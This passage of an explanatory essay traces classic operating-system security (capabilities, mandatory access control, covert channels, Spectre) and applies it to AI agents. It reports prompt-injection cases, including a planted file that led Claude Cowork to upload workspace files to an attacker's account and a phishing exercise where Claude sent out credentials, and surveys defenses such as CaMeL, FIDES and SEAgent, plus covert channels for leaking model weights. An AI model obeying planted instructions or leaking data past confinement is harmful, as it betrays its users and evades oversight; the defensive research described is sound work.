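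Capsicum added capabilities to an existing Unix system, FreeBSD. When a Unix program opens a file, the kernel gives it a file descriptor, a small number the program uses to refer to the file. A descriptor is already close to a capability, since a program can't forge one but can pass it to another program. But it permits too much, because a program with a read-only descriptor may still be able to change the file's permission bits. Capsicum attaches a list of permitted operations to the descriptor, chosen from about 60.

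A program can then enter "capability mode", which it cannot leave. It can no longer open a file by its full path, look up other processes or connect to a network address of its choice. It can use only the descriptors it already holds and any that other programs pass to it. With a descriptor for one directory, it can open files only inside that directory. Descriptors also help with check-then-use flaws like those in Multics. As Jonathan Anderson puts it, a path is a list of instructions for finding a file, so another process can change where it leads after the check. An open descriptor keeps referring to the same file.

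Watson and colleagues needed about ten lines of code to sandbox tcpdump, a network tool with a history of security flaws, and about 100 for the Chromium browser. One existing sandbox of this kind had taken 22,000 lines.

Capabilities have nevertheless stayed marginal. Miller and colleagues blame two more myths, that nobody can take a capability back and that capabilities inevitably spread. Both are false of most real systems. For example, Ann can give Ben a capability for a small program that forwards his requests to a file, then switch that program off later. Compatibility probably mattered more. Programs written for Unix expect to open things by name, and in capability mode even the usual ways of starting another program stop working. Converting a program means finding out what it needs and rewriting it to receive those things explicitly. Chromium took only 100 lines because its developers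 had already split it into separate processes. An agent that works through shell commands would be among the hardest programs to convert, since those commands refer to nearly everything by name.

### Prompt injection as a confused deputy

An agent has the user's authority and reads text from people who lack it. If an attacker's text leads the agent to use that authority on the attacker's behalf, the agent is a confused deputy. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes indirect injection, where the attacker plants instructions in a web page or document that the agent will retrieve, from direct injection, where the attacker's instructions reach the agent as part of its user's input. Anthropic described a case of each in May 2026.

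The indirect case involved Claude Cowork, a desktop agent for office work that runs code in a virtual machine. Cowork had an egress control, which limited the outside destinations its sandbox could send data to. The approved domains included Anthropic's own, because the product can't work without it. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file in the user's workspace could carry hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the workspace and uploaded them to that account. The egress control let the data through because the destination was on the approved list.

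Anthropic had thought of the list of approved domains as a filter on destinations. It now thinks each entry is better seen as a "capability grant", because approving a domain approves every function reachable through it, which in this case included uploading files to any customer's account. The staff at Tymshare made much the same mistake when they gave the compiler permission to write to a whole directory because it needed to write to one file.

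Strictly, the list entry was broader than an object capability, and Anthropic's repair narrowed it. A proxy inside the virtual machine now passes only requests that carry the session token issued to that machine, so the permission covers only one account on the service. The attacker's key was also a sort of capability, since holding it was enough to use the account. But the key was a string of characters, so it could arrive in an ordinary file. Miller and colleagues note that nearly all capability systems keep capabilities separate from data, so a program can't gain one just by reading text.

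The direct case was Anthropic's phishing exercise, in which Claude sent out a user's cloud credentials in 24 of 25 attempts. Claude could read the credentials because it ran with the user's rights, although the task the user thought they were starting didn't need those credentials. The user was arguably the first confused deputy, and the agent the second. Anthropic remarks that a human contractor given the same script would have done the same, and that a classifier has nothing unusual to detect when the user types the instruction. When staff later shared the prompt on Slack, somebody pointed out that some of the company's own agents read Slack, so they added a marker to the thread to help them notice if an agent picked the prompt up.

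### CaMeL: plan first, read later

Training makes models harder to trick. Anthropic reports that on one benchmark, attacks on its model Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, but 5 to 6% of the time when attackers could adapt and try 100 times. CaMeL, a defense that Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, doesn't rely on the model to resist attacks. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. Suppose a user asks an agent to find Bob's address in a chat channel and send him a note about a meeting.

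1. A "privileged" model reads the user's request and writes a short program with three steps: fetch the messages, extract Bob's address, send the note there.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and fetches the messages. The privileged model never sees them.
3. A "quarantined" model, which has no tools, reads the messages and returns an address. If one of the messages contains an instruction to forward the whole channel to a stranger, it has no effect, because the program has no such step.
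4. The planted text might still make the quarantined model return the wrong address. The interpreter therefore tags every value with its source and with who may read it. Before the note goes out, a policy written in advance checks the tags and allows or refuses the call.

CaMeL is short for "Capabilities for Machine Learning", but its tags are not capabilities in Hardy's sense. They describe data and grant no authority, so they are closer to information-flow labels. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) accordingly classes CaMeL and similar systems as forms of classical integrity protection. CaMeL does share one idea with object capabilities, that authority should follow from an explicit choice by the person who holds it. The user's request determines which tools the agent may call, and outside text can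 only supply values or select among steps already in the plan.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) summarized CaMeL's results as eliminating nearly all attacks on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and chat tasks, with little loss in completed tasks. The loss was larger in later tests. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested five models in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, using a separate benchmark of multi-step professional tasks. CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. One difficulty is that the privileged model has to write code to handle data it has never seen.

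Those runs used no policies, so they measured only the effect of separating planning from reading. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) found that turning on the policy checks halved the number of AgentDojo banking tasks CaMeL completed. CaMeL was also much slower than lighter defenses in the tests reported in *ToolFence* (2026).

Lighter defenses stop fewer attacks but let the agent get more work done. In *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), newly generated attacks succeeded 17.5% of the time against an undefended agent and 2.5% of the time against one protected by CaMeL, but CaMeL scored only 27.5% for utility. PromptArmor, which screens text before the agent reads it, let 7.5% of attacks through and scored 90% for utility. Many users would choose PromptArmor based on those results, though an attacker who can keep trying has a greater than 7.5% chance of eventually succeeding.

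CaMeL's benefit is also getting harder to measure. Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted AgentDojo for teams of agents and found that, without CaMeL, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1 and never against GPT-5.5. They warn that the benchmark's attacks may be too weak, since adaptive attackers in larger tests have had some success against every leading model.

Peters-Gill and colleagues also found a gap in CaMeL when agents call other agents. They asked a team of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, to send a colleague a summary of some job applications. One agent fetched the data, which contained a planted instruction. The coordinating agent put the summary into its request to a third agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user and also sent the applicants' details to an outsider, even though each agent had followed its own rules. They fixed this by giving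 agents separate channels for instructions and data, with an interpreter that keeps anything derived from a tool's output out of the instructions. With this change, no attack in the benchmark succeeded, but scores on the professional tasks fell by another 3.2 points on average.

Nikolaou and colleagues' extension checks the whole plan before any tool runs. For example, if a rule requires approval before the agent disconnects a computer from the network, the extension can reject a plan that lacks the approval step and show the model where the error is.

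### A misused name and a misread purpose

The Tymshare compiler did the right job, writing debugging output to the file the customer named, but it used the wrong authority to do it. A capability fixes that by making the choice of authority explicit. An AI agent following injected instructions may choose the right authority for every call and still do the wrong job. If a user asks it to deal with the morning's email, it needs permission to read the inbox and send replies. Planted text can make the agent use those same two permissions against the user, even if it holds them as capabilities.

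A designer also can't simply forbid agents to take instructions from what they read. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an agent that is asked to summarize a report of a software problem, finds that it depends on a second report, and sensibly decides to summarize both. Tool documentation also changes an agent's behavior, by design. They compare this to programs that load new code while running. Web browsers make that tolerable by tracking where each script came from and restricting what it can touch, but agents mostly lack reliable ways to do either. CaMeL does track sources, but it can't plan for a request such as "do the tasks listed in this file", because it doesn't let the model that writes the plan read the file. CaMeL also treats the user's own words as trusted, so in the phishing exercise it would have planned the theft as requested, and only a policy on where credentials may go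 could have stopped the theft.

An agent's user also grants authority differently. Tymshare's customer could have handed over a capability for one output file, but an agent's user types a sentence, which something has to translate into permissions. For a request to comment on one problem report, Christodorescu and colleagues would let the agent open that report and write in its comment box, but do nothing else. If the user then asks for a summary, the permissions should change again, but by then the agent may have read an attacker's text. Narrow permissions don't correct a misreading of the user's purpose, but they limit the damage. If an agent can only read one report and answer its user, an attacker can trick it into writing a bad summary but not into emailing anyone's files.

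## Can rules that users cannot change contain a program they trust?

On Unix, Ann decides who may read her files, and any program she runs can change those permissions too. Under mandatory access control, the system or its administrator sets some of the access rules, and ordinary users and their programs cannot change them. These rules can stop a program Ann trusts from copying her secrets into somebody else's files. They also block a good deal of legitimate work, and designers who apply them to AI agents have had the same problem.

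### A Trojan horse with valid permissions

A Trojan horse is a program with a hidden function that its user would not have chosen. Suppose Ben writes a text editor and Ann starts using it. Ann has a secret letter that only she can read. Ben creates an empty file and sets its permissions so that he can read it and Ann can write to it. When Ann opens the editor, it runs with her rights, reads the letter and copies it into Ben's file. The kernel checks both steps and allows them because Ann may read the letter and write to the file.

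Ann made no mistake with her permissions, and stricter ones would not have helped. The editor could also have changed the permissions on the letter, since Ann owns it. Nita-Rotaru, whose lecture slides trace a similar attack through the access lists of two files, points out that buggy software also becomes a Trojan horse once an attacker exploits the bug. An agent that follows planted instructions in effect becomes one too, although nobody hid anything in the agent.

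### Two rules against leaks, and the same two reversed

Military offices already had rules for secret papers, and the Air Force paid for research on stating them mathematically. Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, reported the first results. In the model that grew out of this work, every process and every file carries a label. In the simplest case the labels are levels, from Unclassified through Confidential and Secret to Top Secret. If L(s) is the label of a process s and L(o) the label of a file o, there are two rules:

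- No reading up: s may read o only if L(s) ≥ L(o).
- No writing down: s may write to o only if L(s) ≤ L(o).

A label can also contain compartments, such as the names of projects. One label is then at least as high as a second only if its level is at least as high and it includes all of the second label's compartments. In an example from Cryptosmith's *MLS Introduction*, a program labeled Secret with compartment Ace can read Secret files that have no compartments, but not Secret files in compartment Bar.

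Now give Ann's letter the label Secret, and let Ben have only a Confidential clearance.

1. Ann runs the editor at Secret. It can read the letter, but it can't write to Ben's Confidential file.
2. Ann runs the editor at Confidential. It can write to Ben's file, but it can't read the letter.
3. Ben sets up a file labeled Secret instead. The editor can copy the letter into it, but Ben can't read the copy.

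The editor can't get around this by changing the labels, because Ann can't change them either. Still, Sandhu notes in *Lattice-Based Access Control Models* that the rules leave covert channels open.

These rules also give no protection against damage that spreads from lower to higher classification levels. In 1984 the virus researcher Fred Cohen showed that a virus placed at the unclassified level of a Bell-LaPadula system could quickly reach every other level. Cryptosmith stresses that this was not a bug in the system, because a Top Secret process may read, and therefore run, an unclassified program.

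Biba's rules for integrity are the reverse. Here the label I measures how far people can rely on something not to be corrupt.

- No reading down: s may read o only if I(s) ≤ I(o).
- No writing up: s may write to o only if I(s) ≥ I(o).

Narisetty and colleagues describe a less strict version, called low-water-mark, in which a process may read less trustworthy data but its level then drops to that of the data. For example, a program that has read a web page could no longer change system files. Most systems that apply integrity labels to agents work roughly like this.

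Secrecy and integrity need separate labels. If one label served for both, a process could read and write only at exactly its own level.

### Why no algorithm can check every access matrix

Under Bell-LaPadula, if labels stay fixed, comparing two labels is enough to determine whether Ben can ever read Ann's letter. This is much harder to determine with an access matrix that owners can change. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved in *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976) that no algorithm can answer the question for every such system.

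Their model consists of a matrix and a fixed set of commands for changing it. A command checks that certain rights are present and then carries out a list of steps. Each step enters or deletes one right, or creates or destroys one subject or object. "If Ann owns the file, enter 'read' for Ben" is a command with one step. Starting from a given matrix, can some sequence of commands put a particular right into a cell that did not have it? (An owner can always give access away, so the analyst first removes trusted people from the matrix.)

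The proof shows that such a matrix can imitate a Turing machine, the standard minimal model of a computer. The machine has a tape divided into cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a current state.

1. Each cell of the tape becomes a subject, and each subject owns the next one, which keeps them in order.
2. The symbol in a cell becomes a right that the subject holds over itself. The subject under the head holds one more right, which stands for the machine's state.
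3. Each move becomes a command. Suppose that in state q, on reading X, the machine writes Y, moves left and enters state p. The command checks that a subject holds q and X, deletes both, gives that subject Y, and gives p to its neighbor on the left.
4. If the head moves past the last cell, the command creates a new subject.

The right that stands for the final state enters the matrix only if the machine reaches that state. No algorithm can tell for every Turing machine whether it will do so, so no algorithm can tell for every matrix whether a right may leak. Analyzing only one protection system doesn't necessarily help, because one fixed set of commands can imitate a universal machine, which runs any program.

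Harrison and colleagues also found a decidable case, in which every command has exactly one step. Such a command can create a subject or enter a right, but not both, so a leak never requires creating more than one new subject. If a system starts with g kinds of right, S subjects and O objects, they calculated that the shortest leaking sequence has at most g(S + 1)(O + 1) + 1 commands, and an algorithm can try every sequence up to that length. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later corrected a proof about this case that wrongly treated rights as if they only accumulate. The case is too narrow for real systems, since even creating a file and becoming its owner takes two steps. According to the textbook chapter *Foundational Results*, Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a more specific system in the same year, for which the time needed to decide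 whether a right can leak grows only in proportion to the system's size.

Harrison and colleagues warned against overinterpreting their theorem. It shows that no single method can determine the safety of every system, but someone may still prove that a particular system is safe.

The theorem has nevertheless influenced agent software. *enclawed* (2026), a design for hardening the gateway between an AI assistant and the services it uses, rejects the general access matrix as undecidable and adopts Bell-LaPadula. It leaves Biba's rules for future work, which is a serious gap for an assistant that reads outside text, because prompt injection, like Cohen's virus, comes from less trusted sources. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) considers an agent that can't read some data but can approve another agent's access to it, which amounts to holding one of the commands that change the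 matrix. Parisel maps which agents could influence which others, so that people can review the riskiest combinations, but doesn't try to predict exactly what the agents will do.

### From the Orange Book to Android

The US government tried to create a market for mandatory rules. The Orange Book, under which Multics earned its B2 rating, came out in August 1983, and the Defense Department reissued it as a standard in 1985. Each class above D kept the requirements of the class below it and added more.

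| Class | What it added |
|---|---|
| D | Nothing: the system had failed to reach a higher class |
| C1 | Permissions that owners set |
| C2 | Individual logins and records of who did what |
| B1 | Labels and mandatory rules |
| B2 | A formal security policy, mandatory rules for every subject and object, a search for covert storage channels |
| B3 | A privileged core cleared of code that security doesn't need, a search for covert timing channels |
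| A1 | Formal specification and verification of the design |

Few vendors sought the top rating. One project estimated that the extra work for high assurance added 26% to its labor hours, according to Cryptosmith. Steve Lipner, who had managed Bell and LaPadula, later wrote in an article that Van Vleck quotes that if the aim was a rich supply of high-assurance systems with mandatory controls, it was hard to see the result as "anything but failure". He thought the Orange Book had done better at getting vendors to include any security controls at all. Customers did not always use the mandatory controls they got. Honeywell shipped Multics with all users and all data at the lowest label, so the mandatory rules blocked nothing until a site assigned other labels.

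The National Security Agency published SELinux around the start of 2001, and it has been part of the standard Linux kernel since 2003. SELinux can handle secrecy levels, but it mainly relies on a simpler mechanism. The policy assigns each process to a domain and each file to a type, then lists what each domain may do to each type, and SELinux forbids everything else. For example, if a web server's domain may only read web pages and write logs, an attacker who takes over the server can't read people's home directories, even if the server runs as root.

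This often went wrong in practice. If an administrator moved the web pages to a new directory, the pages could end up with the wrong type, and the server could no longer read them even though the ordinary permission bits looked fine. The proper repair was to relabel the files, but many administrators instead ran a single command that stopped SELinux from enforcing anything, and installation guides for commercial software often told them to. Red Hat's versions of Linux settled on a "targeted" policy that mainly confines network services and by default leaves programs started by a logged-in user unconfined. Ben's editor would work under this policy, but SELinux would also not confine a hijacked agent that a programmer had started from a terminal.

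Android has had more success with SELinux. Google introduced it in 2013 in a mode that only recorded violations, and has enforced it throughout the system since Android 5.0 in 2014. Google and the phone makers write the policy, and the owner normally doesn't see it and can't easily switch it off. They can write it because they know every system service on the phone and can test the rules before selling it. They don't need to know what each downloaded app is for, because ordinary apps share a few standard domains and other mechanisms separate one app from another. On a server, the person affected by a wrong rule often had not written it, and could turn it off.

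### Why labels creep upward

If a process combines two pieces of data, the result has to be at least as secret as each of them. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) expresses this through lists of permitted readers. If A, B and C may read one document, and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a text based on both. After a few more combinations, the list may be empty.

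Users of military systems accumulated overclassified files, because a document written at Secret stayed Secret even after its author removed everything sensitive. Someone had to declassify it by deliberately lowering its label. This became urgent when commanders wanted to turn highly classified intelligence into orders for units whose radios could receive only Secret or lower. According to Cryptosmith, system builders installed privileged programs that bypassed the mandatory rules to lower the labels. Those programs became part of the trusted computing base, and a mistake in one of them could release anything. The two Bell-LaPadula rules don't specify who may lower a label, so a system that relabeled every file Unclassified on request could obey both without protecting anything.

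Language models make labels creep faster. An analyst can often work out from an ordinary program's code which inputs affect which outputs, but a model has no such code. Christodorescu and colleagues conclude that, for now, we can only assume that a model's output carries the labels of all its inputs.

*Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often that assumption is wrong. In calls to language models from 2,103 families of open-source projects, 12–14% of the inputs did not reach the output. The paper's tool examines the model's attention, the part of its computation that carries information from one place in a text to another. In a test on an agent, the tool removed about half of the unnecessary labels. It can be set to miss about 1% of real flows, but that figure is an average and holds only if new calls resemble the ones used for calibration, and an attacker will try to produce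 calls that don't. Even more precise tracking should leave most labels in place, because the other 86–88% of inputs did reach the output and should pass on their labels.

### Mandatory rules for agents

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built an agent called FIDES that tracks an integrity label and a list of permitted readers for every piece of data. Before the agent uses a tool, ordinary software checks that untrusted data has not influenced an action with serious consequences, and that whoever will receive the data is allowed to read it. These checks closely resemble Biba's rules and "no writing down".

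Once a basic agent with these checks opens an email from a stranger, everything it does afterwards counts as untrusted, so the checks can block its later actions. FIDES therefore stores the email in a variable and, like CaMeL, keeps the text away from the model that plans the work. Unlike CaMeL's planning model, this one plans as it goes along. It can pass the variable to a tool or have a quarantined model answer a yes-or-no question about the email. A policy can then let the agent act on the answer, because an attacker can do little with one bit.

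In tests on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent without checks. With the checks on, none succeeded against either the basic agent or FIDES. With no attack under way, the agents completed the following percentages of ordinary tasks.

| | Office | Travel | Banking | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Basic agent with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
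| FIDES with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

FIDES recovered some of the lost work, except in travel, where the rules seldom blocked the basic agent and GPT-4o had trouble using variables correctly. With OpenAI's o1 model, the travel score rose to 68%. Both models are now old, and current ones would probably lose less. The count of zero successful attacks comes from tests in which Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted wherever the benchmark plants an attack. That gave them a clear baseline, but nobody who runs a real agent has a list of where attacks will appear.

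*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) presents SEAgent, a mandatory access control framework with rules in the style of SELinux. SEAgent labels tools, databases and agents, and records which passed information to which. One rule blocks a tool that could make a sensitive change if an unvetted outside source appears anywhere earlier in the chain. Another blocks email once the agent has read sensitive personal data.

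SEAgent cut the success rate of attacks in AgentDojo from 39.14% to 0%. But Ji and colleagues used AgentDojo only to measure protection, so their results don't show how many of its ordinary tasks an agent could still complete. They tested usefulness on API-Bank, a set of 214 tasks involving 52 tools, where the score fell from 72.97% to 68.29%. Costa and colleagues saw a far larger loss, but on different tasks. In a separate test with teams of agents, Ji and colleagues left the rules switched off.

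In another version of the API-Bank test, SEAgent raised two false alarms, both when an agent had looked something up in Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. Ji and colleagues note that labeling Wikipedia as trusted would have prevented them. But anyone can edit Wikipedia, so with that label an attacker could influence what goes into a patient's health record by editing an article.

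SEAgent also allows any action that no rule matches. SELinux denies any action that no rule allows, as Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults recommends. Some SEAgent rules can ask the user instead of refusing, and the user can reply "always allow", which adds a permanent exception, so these rules are hardly mandatory.

*APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) deals with an agent that has lost permissions by reading something untrusted. It proves that further reading can never restore them, but offers ways around the problem. The agent can start a disposable copy of itself to read the suspect text. The copy may return only a value from a fixed list, and the original agent keeps its label. Alternatively, an outside authority (a person, a fixed rule or another model) can approve one exact action, and the approval expires with that action. APPA also judges each action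 by the label the agent would have afterwards. A check of only the current label would find nothing wrong with a tool that reads a confidential ledger and emails it in a single step.

Kravchenko and colleagues observed no successful attacks in 1,320 protected runs, with utility between 64.2% and 91%. The corresponding author works for Archestra, an agent software company, so an independent test would be welcome. The researchers acknowledge that a hijacked copy can still return a false value from the list. Deciding whether to trust that value is another case of declassification, and somebody still has to do it.

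### Who writes the policy, and how to label mixed text

Google can write a policy for Android's system services because each service's job stays the same, whereas an agent's job changes with each user request. Costa and colleagues found that about 43% of AgentDojo's banking and chat tasks require actions that depend on what the agent reads, compared with 5% of office tasks and 10% of travel tasks. Many of the banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and do what it says, which is the kind of request that CaMeL can't plan for. FIDES blocks most of these tasks, as its designers intended, because a rule based on where data comes from can't distinguish them from attacks. Kim and colleagues describe a similar trade-off for agents generally, in which giving a model more freedom to choose its own steps makes it easier for an attacker to redirect.

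No one person knows enough to write the whole policy. The maker of a tool knows whether it sends data out, and a company's administrator knows which data is confidential, but only the user knows what the task is for. Ji and colleagues had a model propose labels and people correct them. That is manageable for 52 tools, but a shell command has no fixed label, since the same command can delete a scratch file or a customer database. If users decide case by case, the rules are no longer mandatory, and Ann is again approving whatever the editor requests. It seems more promising to keep mandatory rules for the few things no task should involve, and to set narrower permissions for each task within those rules. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) likewise recommends using information-flow labels in addition to least privilege.

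A system that labels data must also decide how much text each label covers. An email has a sender's address, which mail servers can authenticate, and a body, which may contain anything, so FIDES labels each field separately. But a trusted colleague's message may quote a stranger, and a shared report may contain paragraphs from ten people and a pasted web page. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists deciding what to label separately as an open challenge, because a model processes everything it reads as one stream of text. An agent that reads an office inbox will lose its permissions almost at once if such messages count as wholly untrusted. But if a whole message counts as trusted because a colleague sent it, the agent will give the stranger's words the same weight as the colleague's.

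## Can a confined program be kept from leaking information?

Designers cannot completely stop a confined program from leaking information if it shares a machine with other programs. They can close the obvious routes, such as files and messages, and slow down most of the others, but a program that knows a secret can nearly always signal it through some side effect of its work. How much this matters depends largely on the size of the secret. At one bit per second, a program could leak an encryption key in under ten minutes, but it would need about a quarter of a million years to leak a terabyte of model weights, the numbers an AI model learns in training.

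### The customer and the service

Suppose Ben has written a program that calculates income tax. To use it, Ann has to enter her income, but she doesn't want Ben to find out what she earns. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) called the program that asks for work the "customer" and the program that does it the "service". The confinement problem is how to stop the service from passing on the data the customer gives it.

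Lampson thought designers already knew how to keep a service away from the customer's other files. The difficulty is stopping it from leaking the data it needs for its job. A leak is also harder to notice than bad work. If the program gets Ann's tax wrong, she has the wrong figure as evidence, but she will probably never know if it tells Ben her income.

Lampson listed seven ways a service could leak, and sorted them into three kinds of channel. (A. G. Fraser of Bell Laboratories contributed the last two.)

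| What the tax program could do | Kind of channel |
|---|---|
| Remember Ann's income until Ben next runs the program | Storage |
| Write it to a permanent file in Ben's directory | Storage |
| Write it to a temporary file and let Ben read that before it disappears | Storage |
| Send a message to one of Ben's processes | Storage |
| Encode it in the bill, which Ben has to see | Legitimate |
| Open and close a file that Ben can test for being in use | Storage |
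| Work the machine harder or less hard, so that Ben's programs slow down or speed up | Covert |

The tax program can signal Ben through a file he can test, because many systems won't let anyone write to a file while somebody else is reading it. Ben tries to open the file for writing and notes a 1 if the attempt fails because the tax program has it open, or a 0 if it succeeds. The tax program only reads the file, so a rule against writing would not stop the leak.

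Lampson used "covert channel" to mean a channel not meant for communication at all, such as the load on the system. Later writers used the term more broadly, calling the file trick a covert storage channel and the system load a covert timing channel.

### Isolation, trust and masking

A confined program must retain no information from one call to the next. If it meets that condition, Lampson said, total isolation is enough to confine it, meaning that it may not call any other program. But a totally isolated program can do very little, because opening a file is a call to the supervisor, and even a program that makes no requests depends on the supervisor for its share of memory and processor time.

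The transitivity rule is more practical. It lets a confined program call another program if that program is also confined or the customer trusts it. The supervisor serves everybody, so nobody can confine it and the customer has to trust it. Its designers must then find and block every channel that runs through it. Lampson doubted that any rigorous method could find them all in even a moderately complex system.

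For legitimate and covert channels, Lampson proposed masking, which lets the customer decide what goes into the channel. Ann would write her own bill. Lampson admitted that this seems absurd, but compared it to a purchase order. Ben publishes his prices, Ann works out what she owes, and the program can refuse the job if the amount is wrong. For covert channels, the enforcement rule requires the supervisor to make the program's effect on the machine match what the customer specified, for example by slowing the program down or adding unnecessary disk reads, so that the load looks the same whatever Ann earns.

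Lampson expected enforcement to take a lot of resources. Customers who could accept some leakage could use fewer resources by limiting how fast the covert channels could carry data. Much of the later work on practical systems took this approach.

### A proved kernel that leaked

In *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis*, Millen recalls a meeting at the research organization MITRE about an experimental security kernel. Millen had just proved mathematically that the kernel satisfied the Bell-LaPadula model. Millen found it "profoundly disturbing" when the kernel's designer, Lee Schiller, then explained how a process at a high security level could signal to one at a lower level by using up the disk quota.

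Loepere (1984), in *Covert Channel Analysis*, an internal Multics bulletin, describes a similar channel that uses a shared disk:

1. To send a 1, the high process fills the disk. To send a 0, it leaves some room.
2. The low process asks for a little disk space. If the system refuses, it notes a 1, and otherwise a 0.
3. The two processes repeat this for each bit.

Neither process breaks a Bell-LaPadula rule, because the high process writes only to its own files and the low process reads no files. Loepere explains that covert channels use unlabeled information that programs can both affect and observe. The amount of free space on a disk is one example. Millen's proof could therefore be correct and still miss the leak, because the model it relied on covered only things with labels.

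This particular channel is easy to close. If every process has a fixed share of the disk, and the shares add up to no more than the whole, one process can't detect whether another has used up its share. But space in one share may then sit empty while another process runs out. Administrators can also leave the channel open and monitor it, since a program that keeps requesting space on a full disk looks suspicious.

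Finding the channels is harder. According to Loepere, the Multics method was to shut several people who knew the system in a room, where they proposed ways to abuse each mechanism and criticized one another's ideas. This method can find only the channels that someone in the room thinks of. New protection rules can also create channels. *A Note on Lipner's Comment on the Confinement Problem* (Saltzer, 1975) identifies this problem in a rule that raises the label of whatever a process creates to match the most secret thing the process has read. A label that changes in response to secret data can itself carry information, so designers who let an agent's labels change as it reads should check who can see them.

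### Leaks through timing

Saltzer was replying to Steve Lipner, who had argued in 1975 that designers could close storage and legitimate channels with little loss of efficiency. Lipner thought timing channels were the difficult part, because closing them seemed to directly reduce performance by an unreasonable amount.

Many people at the time doubted that timing channels were worth closing. In *Timing Channels*, Van Vleck (1990) describes telling Bob Mullen, a colleague at Honeywell, in about 1976 that they were too slow and noisy to matter. A few days later Mullen showed him two processes running on MIT's Multics under its normal load. When somebody typed a phrase into one, the other printed it a few seconds later, occasionally with an X in place of a letter. The sender either read certain pages of a public file or left them alone. The receiver then read the same pages and timed how long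 they took to arrive, since pages already in memory arrived faster.

Mullen pointed out that noise would not prevent leaks, because a suitable code can get a message through a noisy channel. Van Vleck concluded that any resource a system allocates according to demand can be used as a channel. To prevent leaks through the processor, the scheduler would have to give each secrecy level fixed time slots and leave the processor idle when a level didn't need its slot. This explains Lipner's pessimism, since time-sharing had been invented to use that idle time.

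The Orange Book's chapter *A Guideline on Covert Channels* calls a rate above 100 bits per second high. Many computer terminals ran at about that speed, and it seemed wrong to call a system secure if it leaked data as fast as a terminal normally printed it. As a compromise, the chapter accepts channels below one bit per second in most settings, because removing them could be very costly. Where possible, systems should also be able to record the use of any channel that could carry more than one bit in ten seconds.

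Faster hardware soon made these limits hard to meet. In *On Introducing Noise into the Bus-Contention Channel*, Gray explains how two processors that share a path to memory can signal over it. The sender transmits 1,000 bits per second by either flooding the path with requests or sending none during each thousandth of a second, and the receiver reads each bit by measuring how quickly its own requests go through.

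The receiver needs a clock to read such signals, so Hu, of Digital Equipment Corporation, developed "fuzzy time", which makes every clock a program can use inaccurate. The company built it into its VAX security kernel, a hypervisor meant for the Orange Book's top rating. Programs can also use a disk's "finished" signal as a clock, so the kernel held back all such events and delivered them in batches at random intervals averaging 20 milliseconds. The receiver could then take only about 50 readings per second, and the sender couldn't tell when the next one was due.

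Hu reported that the channel fell to less than ten bits per second, and other work on the kernel found that the defense used 5 to 6% of processor time. But Gray learned that the ten-bit figure came from timing an attack written by the kernel's own team, so the channel could carry at least that much, and a cleverer attack might have been faster. Neither Hu nor Gray could calculate the maximum. Trostle's (1993) mathematical model of a fuzzy time system with the same average interval predicted a covert channel of roughly 50 bits per second.

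Fuzzy time also left programs without an accurate clock, which is unacceptable for some jobs, and Gray suspected that it slowed databases. Gray proposed instead switching the path to memory at random between a secure mode and a faster, insecure one. Designers could then calculate exactly how much speed they would give up for a given reduction in leakage.

### Spectre and Meltdown

By the 2010s, cloud companies rented parts of the same computer to unrelated customers, and web browsers ran programs from the sites people visited. In January 2018, researchers disclosed Meltdown and Spectre, two families of attack that used timing to get around the hardware's barriers between programs.

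Both attacks exploit the way fast processors work ahead. These processors often run an instruction before it is clear whether it will be needed, and discard the result if it isn't. But the discarded work may already have brought data into the cache, a small, fast memory inside the processor, and that data stays there. A program can detect what is in the cache by timing its own reads, much as Mullen's receiver did with pages.

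Meltdown mainly affected Intel processors. When a program tried to read kernel memory, the processor blocked the read, but only after instructions executed early had used the forbidden value to choose what to load into the cache. The program could then work out the value by timing memory accesses. Spectre affected nearly every modern processor. It caused the processor to execute instructions early in another program or the kernel, leaving traces of that program's or the kernel's secrets in the cache.

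Lampson's service leaks on purpose, but a Spectre attack can extract secrets from a program that was not written to leak them. In 1990, Van Vleck had proposed letting a program handle secrets only after somebody had examined it for Trojan horses. Spectre undermines this remedy, because a program could correctly pass the examination and still leak. Leaks had also become faster. In its discoverers' tests, Meltdown copied protected memory at hundreds of kilobytes per second, tens of thousands of times the rate considered high in the Orange Book.

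Some of the repairs resembled the old ones. Browser makers reduced the precision of the clocks available to web pages, which is a form of fuzzy time, and Chrome later put pages from different sites into separate processes. Operating systems removed most of the kernel's memory from the address spaces of ordinary programs, which slowed programs that call the kernel often. Researchers kept finding related flaws for years. Processor designers had treated the cache as an internal way to gain speed, outside the rules about who may read what, just as the Bell-LaPadula model had left out free disk space.

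### Why the size of the secret matters

An N-bit secret takes N/R seconds to leak through a channel that carries R bits per second. The table shows these times for the two rates in the Orange Book guideline.

| Secret | Size in bits | At 1 bit per second | At 100 bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
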